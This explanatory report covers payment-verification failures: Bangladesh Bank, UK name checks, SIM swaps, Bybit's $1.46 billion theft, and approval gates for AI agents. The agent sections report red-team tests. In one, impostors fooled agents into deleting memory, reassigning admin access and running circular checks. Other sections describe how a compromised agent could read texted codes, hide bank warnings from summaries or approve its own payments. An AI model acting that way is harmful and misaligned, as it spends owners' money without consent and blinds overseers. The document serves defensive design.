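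The payments also needed to wait for the answer. The New York Fed has denied making missteps and says that its clients and SWIFT are mainly responsible for preventing unauthorised transfers. It can hardly hold every payment until the client confirms, because it handles about $800 billion a day and a former employee said clients often took up to three days to reply, but it could hold unusual ones. A rule that delayed any payment from Bangladesh Bank to an individual would have held all four payments to Manila and none of the previous 285.

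### Checking the name on the account

An account-name check, unlike a callback, doesn't depend on reaching someone. The UK's version, Confirmation of Payee, runs when a customer starts a payment. The payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name, sort code and account number belong together, and the payer sees the result before sending any money. If Studco had been paying from one British account to another, it would have entered "Olympic Steel Inc" and learned that the account belonged to someone else. The account holder was Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer of the credit union, who had answered a job advertisement and evidently believed she was handling payments for a real-estate business.

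The UK's Payment Systems Regulator told the biggest retail banks in 2019 to introduce the check by March 2020, and later extended the requirement to almost all other firms. According to its *Confirmation of Payee Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025), more than 99% of the organisations that start transfers over Faster Payments, the UK's main instant transfer system, now offer the check. Together they complete over 2 million checks a day.

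It is harder to say how much fraud the check prevents. The relevant category in Britain is *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Vixio reported that, after the first phase, the regulator concluded the check had reduced accidental misdirection and prevented an even larger rise in this kind of fraud. Because fraud was rising at the time, the conclusion about fraud depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the check. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) later forecast that wider use would reduce some types, such as impersonation scams. In November 2025 it called the check "a significant success story", but its supporting figures mostly measured how many firms and payments the check covers.

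Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) compared the last nine months of 2023 with the nine months from October 2024 and found that losses from comparable scams had dropped by about 21%, or £73 million a year. It attributes the drop mainly to an October 2024 rule that requires banks to reimburse many victims, partly because losses fell most at the firms that had the most fraud to begin with. It gives no separate figure for name checks. Their effect would be difficult to isolate in these data, because around 250 smaller firms had to introduce them by the end of the month the reimbursement rule took effect, and the biggest banks had already been using them for years. Name checks very probably stop some fraud, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

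The EU now has a similar requirement, called Verification of Payee. Since 9 October 2025, the Instant Payments Regulation has required banks and other payment firms in the euro area to check, free of charge, whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a transfer in euros. The customer can still go ahead after a warning, and business customers can opt out of the check when they submit many payments as a batch. Opting out spares them dozens of trivial mismatches, but a finance manager is also most likely to overlook a false account number in a batch.

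### What US banks owe when the names don't match

The United States has no comparable general duty, and Studco's lawsuit against 1st Advantage shows how a name mismatch can go unchecked as a result. Studco sued the credit union for accepting money meant for Olympic Steel into Taylor's account. The credit union's software had flagged the mismatch on every deposit, but it recorded the warnings in a report without alerting anyone, and no employee read them until Studco's president got in touch. The software produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings every day, some for nothing more than a missing initial.

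The trial court found that the credit union had no reasonable routine for acting on this information and awarded Studco the full $558,868.71. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed the decision in March 2025. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that Virginia and other states have adopted for such transfers, a receiving bank may rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. The appeals court held that "know" means actual knowledge, so the bank has no duty to check for a mismatch, and failing to notice one that a careful bank would have found doesn't count as knowing.

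The court's reasons are mostly practical. The US bank-to-bank system processes over 33 billion transfers a year, and payments would slow down badly if bank employees had to examine every harmless discrepancy. The law puts the loss on the party that dealt with the impostor, which could have avoided it by confirming the account number, as Studco could have done by phone.

However, the rule gives a bank little reason to read its own warnings, because what it learns may make it liable. Judge Wynn, who agreed with the outcome but not with all of the reasoning, thought a court could infer that somebody at the credit union had learned of the mismatch by the time Studco's last two payments, worth more than $150,000, arrived in November. On 25 October, Taylor had tried to send two wires overseas and set off a sanctions alert, so the credit union cancelled them and its compliance manager began looking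 into her account. Wynn still ruled against Studco because he thought the law allows a payer to claim only from its own bank.

As at the New York Fed, a sanctions filter raised an alarm when the fraud controls did not. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). That leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it, and Niemeyer cites similar decisions from two other appeals courts. An American company that pays a changed account should assume that the receiving bank won't check whether the name on the payment matches the name on the account.

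### What a name check misses

Even a careful name check can only show whether the names agree. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank had accomplices or associates open the Manila accounts in May 2015 under the names of people who did not exist. The Justice Department's complaint says the payment orders gave those fake names along with the real account numbers. A name check would probably have reported a match on all four payments to those accounts. It could have caught the Sri Lankan payment, but only because the name was misspelled.

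A criminal can also explain in advance why the account isn't in the supplier's name. An email might say that the supplier now collects its debts through a finance company, and give the name on the account. Or the criminal could register a company with almost the same name as the supplier. In both cases the bank correctly confirms that the name matches the account, but the firm still doesn't know whether the account belongs to its supplier.

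Payers may also ignore a correct warning, because most warnings are false alarms. Frontier Economics counted about 34,700 scam transactions a month among the firms it studied, or roughly 1,150 a day. Suppose the UK's 2 million daily checks include all of these, half of the scams produce a mismatch, and 2% of honest payments also do because of nicknames, trading names and typing errors. Payers would then see about 575 warnings a day about scams and 40,000 about honest payments, so only about one warning in 70 would be about a scam. The 50% and 2% are guesses, but most warnings would still be false alarms with any plausible values.

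A mismatch is still useful if it triggers more than a warning the payer can click through. In this example, the rate is one in 70 among mismatches and one in 1,700 among all payments, which is high enough to justify a phone call when the sum is $48,200. The two checks also complement each other, because a name check can expose the honest bookkeeper's false account number and a callback can expose an account that a criminal has opened in a convincing name.

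### Agents that asked the suspect account

AI agents have made the New York Fed's mistake of sending a query through the suspect system. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and whose instructions it was supposed to follow.

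In one test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address. He falsely claimed that he was their owner, Andy, and that an impostor had stolen his credentials and now controlled his email and Discord accounts. He asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy", and both refused.

The two agents reached the right answer, but their check was worthless. To find out whether someone had taken over Andy's Discord account, they sent the question to that account. Andy replied, "I am still me, your creator," and both agents treated this as proof. An impostor in control of the account would have written much the same thing, so in the formula for callbacks, a yes was about as likely from an impostor as from Andy. The reply should have left the agents as unsure as before.

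The agents then compared notes, and one remarked that the other had "caught it too—good redundancy". But both relied on the same Discord account, so their agreement added as little as the second and third approvals at Medidata. Agents can sometimes correct each other when their judgments differ. In another case, Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira complied. When they exchanged summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira agreed to stop.

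The researcher posing as Andy also offered other evidence, including a photograph. Doug refused it, saying, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." A clerk ignores the phone number in an email for the same reason. But Shapira and colleagues point out that this refusal left an owner who really had lost his accounts with no way to regain the agents' trust. A company solves this problem by keeping the old number on file. The agents had nothing equivalent, and Shapira and colleagues note that agents often can't reach a trusted third party outside the platforms that may be compromised.

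Other agents in the study failed more seriously. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) identifies two further cases as failed identity checks. In one, a stranger changed his Discord display name to match the owner's and opened a private channel, and the agent deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. Gmail's display of the president's photograph misled Medidata's staff in a similar way. In the other case, an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then "double-checked", but both confirmations came from the requester, who wasn't the owner.

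In one test, a researcher who didn't own the agent told it that a bank account number in a stored email was wrong and urged it to correct the record on the mail server. The agent refused repeatedly, even though it had earlier shown the same person sensitive emails. These are single episodes from an exploratory study, so they can't show how often agents handle such requests correctly. The study also used models from early 2026. A newer model might recognise that asking the Discord account is circular, but it would still need someone else to ask. An owner can provide for this in advance by giving the agent a second contact, such as a colleague's phone number, that nobody can change by email or chat.

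That arrangement helps an agent check on a person. A manager who doubts a request from her own agent has a harder problem, because there is no bookkeeper she can call to confirm it. She can still have someone call the supplier about the new account. She can also rely on a payee check, because the bank compares the name with the account number the same way whether a clerk or an agent prepared the payment.

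With an agent, though, it matters more where the name comes from and who sees the bank's answer. When a deceived clerk enters the supplier's name with the criminal's account number, the check shows a mismatch. A compromised agent could enter the account holder's real name instead and get a match, so the name should come from a supplier list that the agent cannot edit. The bank's answer should also go straight to the manager, or stop the payment until she responds. If only the agent receives it, a compromised agent can leave the warning out of its summary, and the warning will go unread, like the ones 1st Advantage filed.

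## Codes sent to a stolen phone number: the Princeton SIM-swap study

A bank can't call a customer about every payment, so many banks text a code instead. When the finance manager approves the $48,200, her bank might text a six-digit code to the mobile number in its records and wait for her to type it into the payment page.

The code is meant to be a *second factor*, a proof of identity or consent that an attacker doesn't get by compromising the first. A criminal who has stolen the manager's password still can't read her texts. The bank assumes that whoever typed the code received the text, that whoever received the text has the manager's phone, and that whoever has her phone is the manager.

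A text goes to a phone number, and the phone company decides which phone that number reaches. Its records link each number to one SIM, the physical or electronic card that identifies a phone to the network. Support staff can change that link for customers who lose or replace a phone. In a *SIM swap*, a criminal gets the phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM the criminal holds. The victim's phone loses service, and the criminal receives her calls and texts.

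Neither the bank nor the manager has made a mistake at this point. The bank sent the right code to the right number. The criminal deceived someone at the phone carrier, which has no part in the payment and may not know that a bank relies on it. Swapping the supplier's number would defeat a callback in the same way.

### Fifty calls to five phone companies

In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested how well US phone companies guarded this step. The four Princeton researchers created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each one at each of five carriers, for a total of 50 accounts. They used every account for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service, said that the SIM seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new card.

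The assistants played a deliberately weak attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number. They followed a script, didn't disguise the number they were calling from and never asked for a supervisor. When they couldn't answer a security question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. After each apparent success, the team made test calls to confirm that the number had moved.

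It moved 39 times out of 50.

| Carrier | Successful swaps (of 10) | Check the caller passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AT&T | 10 | Recent payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), recent payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | None |
| US Mobile | 3 | None |

At the three big carriers, callers passed authentication by describing recent activity on the account. This information isn't always private, because an outsider can influence some of those records without proving anything to the carrier. Other questions relied on addresses, dates of birth or account details, which a real criminal could often buy or look up. The callers didn't use such information, so Lee and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve.

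Tracfone and US Mobile asked no questions that this weak attacker could answer. Their representatives still made nine swaps, so the carriers' software evidently let employees change a SIM even if the caller hadn't passed a check. Some representatives also hinted at parts of the answers, and one at AT&T told the caller whether guesses at a date were getting closer.

### Why failed questions did not stop the caller

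Four of the five carriers had a strong check, a PIN or password, and always asked for it first. But a caller who failed it could move on to another question, and one right answer was enough to pass, even after several wrong ones.

The arithmetic of such a rule is unforgiving. Suppose, hypothetically, that an impostor has a 1% chance of knowing the PIN, a 1% chance of reading a code sent by email and a 90% chance of describing recent activity. If any one of these is enough, the impostor succeeds with probability

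1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.902

or about 90%. If the carrier required all three, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.90, or about one in 11,000. Under the first rule, adding a strong check does nothing to protect the customer, and adding a weak one can ruin the protection she had.

Carriers offer alternatives because a customer who needs a new SIM has often lost the phone that would have proved who she is, and people forget PINs. Lee and colleagues recommended keeping secure alternatives but responding to failed authentication, for instance by delaying the swap for 24 hours and notifying the customer by text or email. The real customer could then object while her phone still worked.

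The researchers made only ten calls to each carrier. A carrier that allowed 74% of fraudulent swaps would still allow all ten about one time in 20. The experiment also covered only prepaid accounts, which made up 21% of US wireless connections at the time, or about 77 million. The researchers tried one contract account at each of the three big carriers and found hints of stronger checks, but they call that evidence anecdotal. Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, overstated the result when she later cited the study as finding that "four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States are successful". The study measured how five carriers handled 50 scripted calls in 2019. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

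### Seventeen websites that needed only the number

A criminal gains more from a stolen number if it can be used to get into other accounts, so the team also examined websites that send codes by phone. They started from a public list of 361 sites that offered text-message codes and were able to test 145 of them. On each site they created an account, then went through the login and password recovery steps.

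On 17 of the sites, some account settings let anyone who controlled the user's phone number take over the account with nothing else. The site would text one code to reset the password and another as the second factor. Because both codes went to the same number, the second step gave no protection against someone who had stolen that number, even though the user saw two separate steps. Thirteen of the 17 sites recommended these settings or applied them by default.

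A larger group of 83 sites recommended or required settings under which a criminal would need the password as well as the phone number. Most of these also offered a stronger option, but that didn't always help. Ten sites recommended a secure method and then suggested a text code or a personal question as a backup, which let an attacker choose the easier method. Seven enrolled users in text codes without telling them and kept them enrolled even if they later picked a better method.

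The researchers reported the problem to all 17 companies in January 2020. Nine had not fixed it when the final paper appeared that August.

### Rules that are still waiting

In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules that respond to the study almost point by point and, according to Lee and colleagues, cite it more than 50 times. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023) requires phone companies to identify customers securely before changing a SIM, have a procedure for failed attempts, notify customers of requests and let them lock their accounts against changes. The rules cover both prepaid and contract customers. They mostly let carriers choose their methods, because the FCC worried that a fixed list would go out of date and show criminals what to prepare for. The FCC also noted that the vast majority of SIM changes are legitimate, and that a customer who fails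 an overly strict check may be unable to call for help in an emergency.

None of this was binding as of June 2026. The FCC had made compliance depend on the White House budget office's review of the paperwork involved. In July 2024 it postponed all the rules until that review was over and told carriers to expect approval in late November 2024 at the earliest, according to tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The government's online copy of the regulations, eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information*, now includes a ban on identifying customers by biographical details, account information, recent payments or call records, but states that carriers needn't comply until the FCC sets a date. The paragraphs that should deal with failed attempts, customer notices and account locks are blank. Carriers may have improved their checks voluntarily, and the FCC found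 that many already had some of these measures.

NIST discourages organisations from relying on phone numbers. It deprecated text codes in a 2016 draft of its identity guidelines, then softened this a year later to "restricted", meaning that organisations may use them but should treat them as carrying known risks. The current version, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues' *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), still classes codes sent over the phone network as restricted. Services at the middle of its three assurance levels must also offer a phishing-resistant method, which gives the user no code that an impostor could ask for. NIST writes the guidelines for US government systems, but banks can adopt them voluntarily.

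British cases suggest that the weakness Princeton found has persisted since the study. In *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, Cavaglieri describes a customer of the mobile company Lebara whom she calls Beth. Scammers contacted Lebara by online chat and failed its security questions on two occasions. On the third, they got another answer wrong, but Lebara still agreed to unlink Beth's email address from the account. When Beth asked about a message confirming a SIM swap she hadn't requested, an adviser told her it was a glitch. The scammers took over two bank accounts and her PayPal account and spent about £3,500, which she later got back.

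### Whether SIM swaps are becoming rarer

SIM-swap figures have fallen in the United States but risen in Britain. The FBI recorded losses of $48.8 million in 2023, $26.0 million in 2024 and $17.4 million in 2025, a fall of 64% in two years. Complaints fell by only 10%, from 1,075 to 971, so most of the decline came from a drop in the average loss, from about $45,000 to $18,000. With only about a thousand complaints a year, a few thefts of several million dollars each could account for much of that drop.

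The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type. If a thief steals someone's phone number to empty her bank account, the complaint and its loss might be counted under identity theft or personal data breach instead of SIM swapping. The FBI separately reports about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million. It links these to criminals who pose as a bank's support staff, and doesn't say how many also involved a stolen number. If 5% of those losses involved a stolen number, that amount would exceed the whole SIM-swap total.

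Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, counts cases that its member companies file in a shared database. Its *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) put the 2024 total at nearly 3,000, which implies about 260 the year before. Its *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reported a further 38% rise in 2025. Cases in the first half of 2026 rose 402% on the same months of 2025, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), and reached 4,109, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026).

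The 402% rise is measured from a low base, since it implies only about 820 cases in the first half of 2025. The whole of 2025 must have had about 4,100, so about 3,300 came in the second half. The first half of 2026 was up by about a quarter on those six months. That is still rapid growth, although Cifas attributes the general rise in its filings partly to better reporting. SIM swapping has very probably increased in Britain, and the FBI's figures don't establish that it has declined in the United States.

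### Following the chain of resets

The Princeton results suggest that any confirmation channel is only as independent as the weakest party able to reassign it. For a text code, that party may be a phone company's support adviser who wants to help a customer with a faulty SIM, however strong the bank's own security is.

The party that can reassign a channel may itself rely on another channel, so a company has to trace these dependencies. It can start by listing everything the attacker already controls, then add each account or phone number that someone could take over using only what is on the list, and repeat this until there is nothing more to add. A channel is independent of that attacker only if it never gets onto the list.

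Another of Cavaglieri's cases shows how quickly criminals with access to someone's email can take over their phone number too. They broke into the email account of a Vodafone customer named Ian, where they could receive the code to reset his Vodafone password and then the authorisation code to move his number to another provider. With the number, they stole £500 from his bank account and bought more than £2,500 of Apple equipment through PayPal.

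An attacker can also use a stolen phone number to get into a mailbox. Thieves who took over the number of a woman named Joanne intercepted security codes from her bank and her email provider, and Vodafone took ten days to return the number. If someone can use a mailbox to reset a phone account and the phone to reset the mailbox, the two are hardly separate channels, and confirming an email by text adds much less security than it seems to.

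### When the agent can read the code

An AI agent often starts with much of the list. Suppose the finance manager gives an agent access to her email, her browser and the text messages that her phone copies to her laptop. The agent prepares the scaffolding payment, and the bank texts her a code. The agent can read the code on the laptop and type it into the payment page. The bank then records a correct code, as it would if she had typed it herself.

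An agent could enter the code without the manager's consent even if no one has deceived a phone company. A compromised agent could do so because planted text told it to. An agent that nobody has tampered with might also do it through overreach, if it treats the code as one more field to fill in to finish its task. In both cases, a correct code is about as likely without her consent as with it, so it doesn't show that she approved the agent's action. The code still offers some protection against a stranger who has only her password.

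The manager would also get less warning than the victim of a SIM swap. Beth, Joanne and Ian all received a text about the swap, and a phone that loses service is hard to ignore. When an agent reads a code, her phone keeps working. If the bank emails her to confirm the payment, an agent that controls her mailbox could archive the email before she sees it.

Identity standards offer little help here. Temoshok and colleagues write that their protections are meant to stop the theft of credentials, not a user's "willful disclosure" of them. A manager who connects her messages to an agent has in effect disclosed every code she will receive, probably without thinking of it that way. She may be happy for the agent to use some of them, such as a code for logging in to a travel site, but the bank can't tell that permission from consent to a payment.

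Common channels hold up differently against a criminal who has only her phone number and an agent that has her email, copied texts and browser:

| Channel | Criminal with her phone number | Agent with her email, texts and browser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply in a chat | Out of reach, unless the number can reset her chat account | Within reach if the agent can write from her account |
| Link in an email | Out of reach, unless the number can reset her mailbox | Within reach |
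| Text code | Within reach | Within reach |
| Authenticator app on the same computer | Out of reach | Within reach if the agent can open the app or see the screen |
| Passkey on a separate phone | Out of reach | Out of reach, if there is no weaker backup |

The value of a chat reply as evidence of approval depends on who can write it. If an agent asks "Shall I pay?" in a workplace chat and can also post from the manager's account, it can approve its own payment. A reply from an account the agent can't use is better evidence, but the agent may have access to the manager's account if it uses a browser where she is already logged in to the chat. An emailed approval link has the same flaw, since anyone who can open the message can click it.

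Advice about SIM swaps doesn't transfer directly to agents. Lee and colleagues recommend authenticator apps over text messages because the apps generate codes on the device itself, with no connection to the phone number, so a criminal who steals the number doesn't receive the codes. But if the app runs on the computer that the agent operates, the agent may be able to read the code from the screen. A text to a phone that doesn't copy its messages elsewhere would be safer against this agent, although weaker against other attackers. Running the app on the manager's phone protects against both the criminal and the agent.

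A passkey gives more protection because there is no code to read. It is a secret cryptographic key that a device uses to answer a challenge from the bank, usually after the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Cavaglieri prefers passkeys because they are tied to a physical device rather than a phone number. If the key is only on the manager's phone, an agent on her laptop can request approval but can't give it.

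That protection is weaker if the passkey synchronises between devices through an online account, as some do, because the laptop could then hold a copy or someone who takes over the account could obtain one. NIST's highest level of assurance requires a key that can't leave its device. The bank has to refuse weaker substitutes, since a "text me a code instead" button would bring back the problem of the ten websites with insecure backups. It also has to ask for the passkey at each payment, because if the manager uses it only to log in, an agent in the same browser can make payments for as long as she stays logged in.

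A firm can often get most of this benefit by limiting what the agent can read. In the scaffolding example, the agent can open a link sent to the company inbox but can't read a text to the manager's own phone, unless she has connected her messages to it. Whether a text code protects a firm therefore depends on what its agent can read, and a new permission can remove that protection. Firms should redo the list whenever they give the agent a new permission.

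Even a passkey that nobody else can use proves only that the manager unlocked her phone and agreed to something. Whether she agreed to the payment the bank then makes depends on what her screen showed.

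## What the approver is shown: a bank experiment, the Bybit theft and agent approval screens

Some banks send the code in a text message that also gives the amount and the account number the bank is about to pay. The finance manager can compare these with what she meant to send before typing the code. If malware on her computer has changed the account number, the message will show the wrong one, and she can choose not to enter the code.

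### Customers who missed a changed account number

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested how well this protects people in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. The team, at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, built a simulated online bank and asked participants to act as customers and make payments using codes sent by text message. For some payments, the researchers imitated malware by changing the payee's account number, so the text message showed a different number from the one the participant meant to pay.

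The university published the results in *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007). When five or more digits had changed, 21% of the fraudulent payments still went through, compared with 61% when only one digit had changed.

The account numbers had eight digits, and a little arithmetic suggests what people may have been doing. Suppose 21% of participants never compared the numbers at all, and the others compared four digits picked at random. Those others would always catch a five-digit change, because only three digits stay the same, but they would miss a one-digit change half the time. Overall, participants would miss 21% of the five-digit changes, and for the one-digit changes they would miss

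0.21 + 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.605

or about 61%. Two results can't confirm a model with two adjustable numbers, and real people are surely more varied than this. But if it is roughly right, a clearer layout would help the people who check part of the number and do nothing for those who don't look.

The 21% is the more useful figure for judging real fraud. To exploit a one-digit change, a thief needs an account whose number differs from the supplier's in a single digit, and for an eight-digit number only 72 such numbers exist. In a later paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions*, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang describe the larger change, which they give as half the digits, as the realistic attack. They also expect people to do worse with international account numbers (IBANs) because they are much longer.

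The experiment could overstate or understate how often real customers miss altered payments. Participants were playing a role with none of their own money at stake, so they may have been less careful than real customers. But they presumably saw altered payments far more often than real customers do, and someone who has never seen a wrong number has little reason to keep looking for one. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so readers can't tell from it how precise the percentages are.

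Alzomai and his co-authors blamed the tedium of repeatedly checking long numbers, and proposed having the phone do it. The phone would photograph the payment on the computer screen, read the text and compare it with the bank's message. In a trial with 12 people, it read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, similarly argue that asking customers to process the same information twice makes them an unnecessary risk. They studied a scheme in which the customer signs what she enters, so she has nothing to check afterwards.

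Both proposals assume that the customer supplied the right account number. The Queensland participants had a number in mind and could have noticed a different one. But a manager who tells an agent to pay the June scaffolding invoice may never have seen the supplier's account number. If the agent fills in a criminal's number instead, the computer screen and the bank's message will show the same wrong number.

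### Dynamic linking

Since September 2019, European payment rules have required something close to the Queensland arrangement. Under the requirement, called *dynamic linking*, the code for a remote payment must be specific to one payee and one amount, the payer must see both, and any change to either must make the code invalid.

The requirement responds to malware that acts after the customer has logged in. *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* (Schneier, 2012) discusses a case in which browser malware showed account holders an offer of training in an "upgraded security system", then moved their money and hid the withdrawal from them. A stronger login can't help once the customer has passed it, so Schneier's answer was to "authenticate the transaction, not the person".

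One German method, chipTAN, shows how a bank can do this. The customer puts her bank card into a small reader with its own display. The card holds a secret key, and the reader produces

code = f(secret key, payee's account number, amount, one-time number)

where f is a calculation that nobody can reproduce without the key. The bank, which can check the result, accepts the code only for the payment that went into it. A thief who steals the code for the $48,200 can't spend it on anything else.

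But if malware changes the account number before the customer asks for a code, the bank receives a request to pay the criminal, and the reader displays the criminal's account number and produces a valid code for it. Dynamic linking ensures that the customer's consent applies to the payment on her display, but she still has to notice that it is the wrong payment. In Queensland, participants failed to notice at least a fifth of the altered payments.

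In *How to Attack PSD2 Internet Banking*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) call the European rules a clear improvement that doesn't account for all the human weak points. Haupert's doctoral thesis, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (2019), includes a user study in which participants often didn't know which steps mattered for security, and so checked the payment details wrongly or not at all. He puts part of the blame on banks, which sometimes give customers misleading information. He also points out that people usually know how much they owe but not the payee's IBAN, which can run to 34 characters. A thief who changes the IBAN but not the amount is therefore changing something customers usually can't check from memory.

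The rules also assume that the display shows the true payment details, which is harder to guarantee when customers start and confirm payments on the same phone. Haupert concluded that most phones in 2019 couldn't offer a secure display, yet the European Banking Authority did not insist on a second device. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) proposes that customers verify the details on two devices, which gives them even more to read but prevents a thief who controls one device from showing the same false details on both.

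### Three signatures at Bybit

In February 2025 the Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion because the people who approved a transaction saw a false description of it. Bybit kept the money in a "cold wallet", an account that it used only for occasional transfers and that required signatures from at least three people. The signers approved transactions through a web page run by another company, Safe.

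On 21 February the signers meant to make a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, signed last. In a livestream two hours after the theft, he said all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the sending wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion and notes that news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

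An interim report by the security firm Sygnia traced the theft to the computer of a developer at Safe, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe and a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusion. The attackers used that computer to alter Safe's web page, without breaking into Bybit. When a Bybit signer was about to sign, the page displayed the intended transfer but sent a different instruction for signature. It worked normally for everyone else. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the altered code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft.

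Requiring three signatures protects a company against one dishonest employee or one stolen key. At Bybit the signers were honest and their keys were safe, but they all relied on the same page to see what they were signing. Several apparent confirmations came from one source, as with the faked colleagues at Arup.

Hardware wallets should have been a better safeguard. These small devices hold a signer's key, and some models display what they are about to sign. An altered web page can't change what appears on that display. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the security firm NCC Group reconstructed what the signers could have seen there (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The genuine and altered requests looked slightly different, but both consisted largely of data that people can't read. Other devices don't display such requests, so their owners have to sign without seeing what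 they are approving.

The most important difference was a single field for the type of operation, which made the wallet run outside code with the wallet's own authority instead of making an ordinary transfer. Even a signer who noticed it might have been reassured, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type on 14 January. The amount field was zero, which an attentive signer might have questioned, but a display limited to payee and amount would have shown a zero payment for a transaction that led to the loss of $1.46 billion.

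Rivas and colleagues conclude that careful review could have prevented the theft, but they don't recommend relying on it. They suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, since a device could show those in plain words, and an internal service that checks each signed transaction against fixed rules before it runs. If the rules had allowed only transfers to Bybit's own wallets, the service would have blocked this instruction whatever the signers believed about it.

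Other cryptocurrency users also seem to judge requests by whether they look familiar. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) reports a study in which 50 people, most of them experienced, answered questions about how they approve transactions. Of these, 64% said they mainly trusted familiar wallet interfaces or recognisable brands, and 32% said they relied on data they could verify. In a second study, 30 people said which simulated requests they would sign. Thirteen would have signed an ordinary request to spend tokens, 13 a request involving a suspicious contract, and 12 a phishing request. A third study, with 128 participants, found that people identified risky requests more accurately when software translated the data into plain language. The translation doesn't help if an attacker controls the software that writes it, as the attacker did at Bybit.

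### When the agent writes the question

A compromised agent that writes its own approval requests already controls what the approver sees, whereas Bybit's attackers had to break into another company to control what the signers saw.

The alternative is a *trusted display*, an approval screen that software outside the agent's reach builds from the actual tool call. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

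Common designs fail at least one of the two conditions. Chat replies and texted codes fail the first if the agent can write or read them, and an ordinary code also doesn't identify the action it unlocks. An approval screen on the manager's own phone prevents the agent from clicking "approve" itself, but if the agent wrote the text on the screen, the manager has approved only the agent's description of the action.

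Kodathala and colleagues designed a system meant to satisfy both conditions. A separate program, the gateway, sits between the agent and the services it uses. When the agent submits a tool call, the gateway writes it in a standard form and calculates a *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the call changes. The gateway then creates an approval screen from the call and sends it to the manager's phone. She approves by using her passkey to sign a message containing the digest, and the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent later submits a different account number, the digests don't match and the gateway doesn't run the call.

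This extends dynamic linking from payee and amount to every detail of the action, which matters because agents do more than make payments. An email, for example, has a subject, a body and perhaps a hidden recipient, and a screen that shows only payee and amount leaves these out. In one test with a simulated approver, 20% of attacks succeeded when the screen showed only payee and amount, and 6% when it showed every detail.

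Tying the approval to the call gave the most dependable protection in the study. When an approval covered a whole session, a compromised agent could always change the action after it was approved or use the same approval twice. Neither attack ever worked against the gateway, which doesn't rely on anyone's attention to stop them.

### Ten ways of pausing an agent

Many developers use a *runtime*, a software framework that runs the agent and can pause it until someone approves an action, instead of writing their own approval step. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They tested nine by running them and reviewed the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two runtimes offered two kinds of approval, which the researchers assessed separately, and one had no built-in approval.

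| Property | Mechanisms measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approved action is the one that runs | 8 | 3 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| The number of pending requests is limited | 7 | None passed |

In the four failures, the action could change between approval and execution. For example, a program allowed to resume the paused agent could replace the payment details, and the runtime would run the new ones under the old approval. Five mechanisms would run an approved action twice if someone restored the agent to an earlier state. From their reading of the documentation and code, the researchers found no runtime that kept a signed record an outsider could verify, so a company that later disputed a payment would have only the runtime's own record that someone had approved it.

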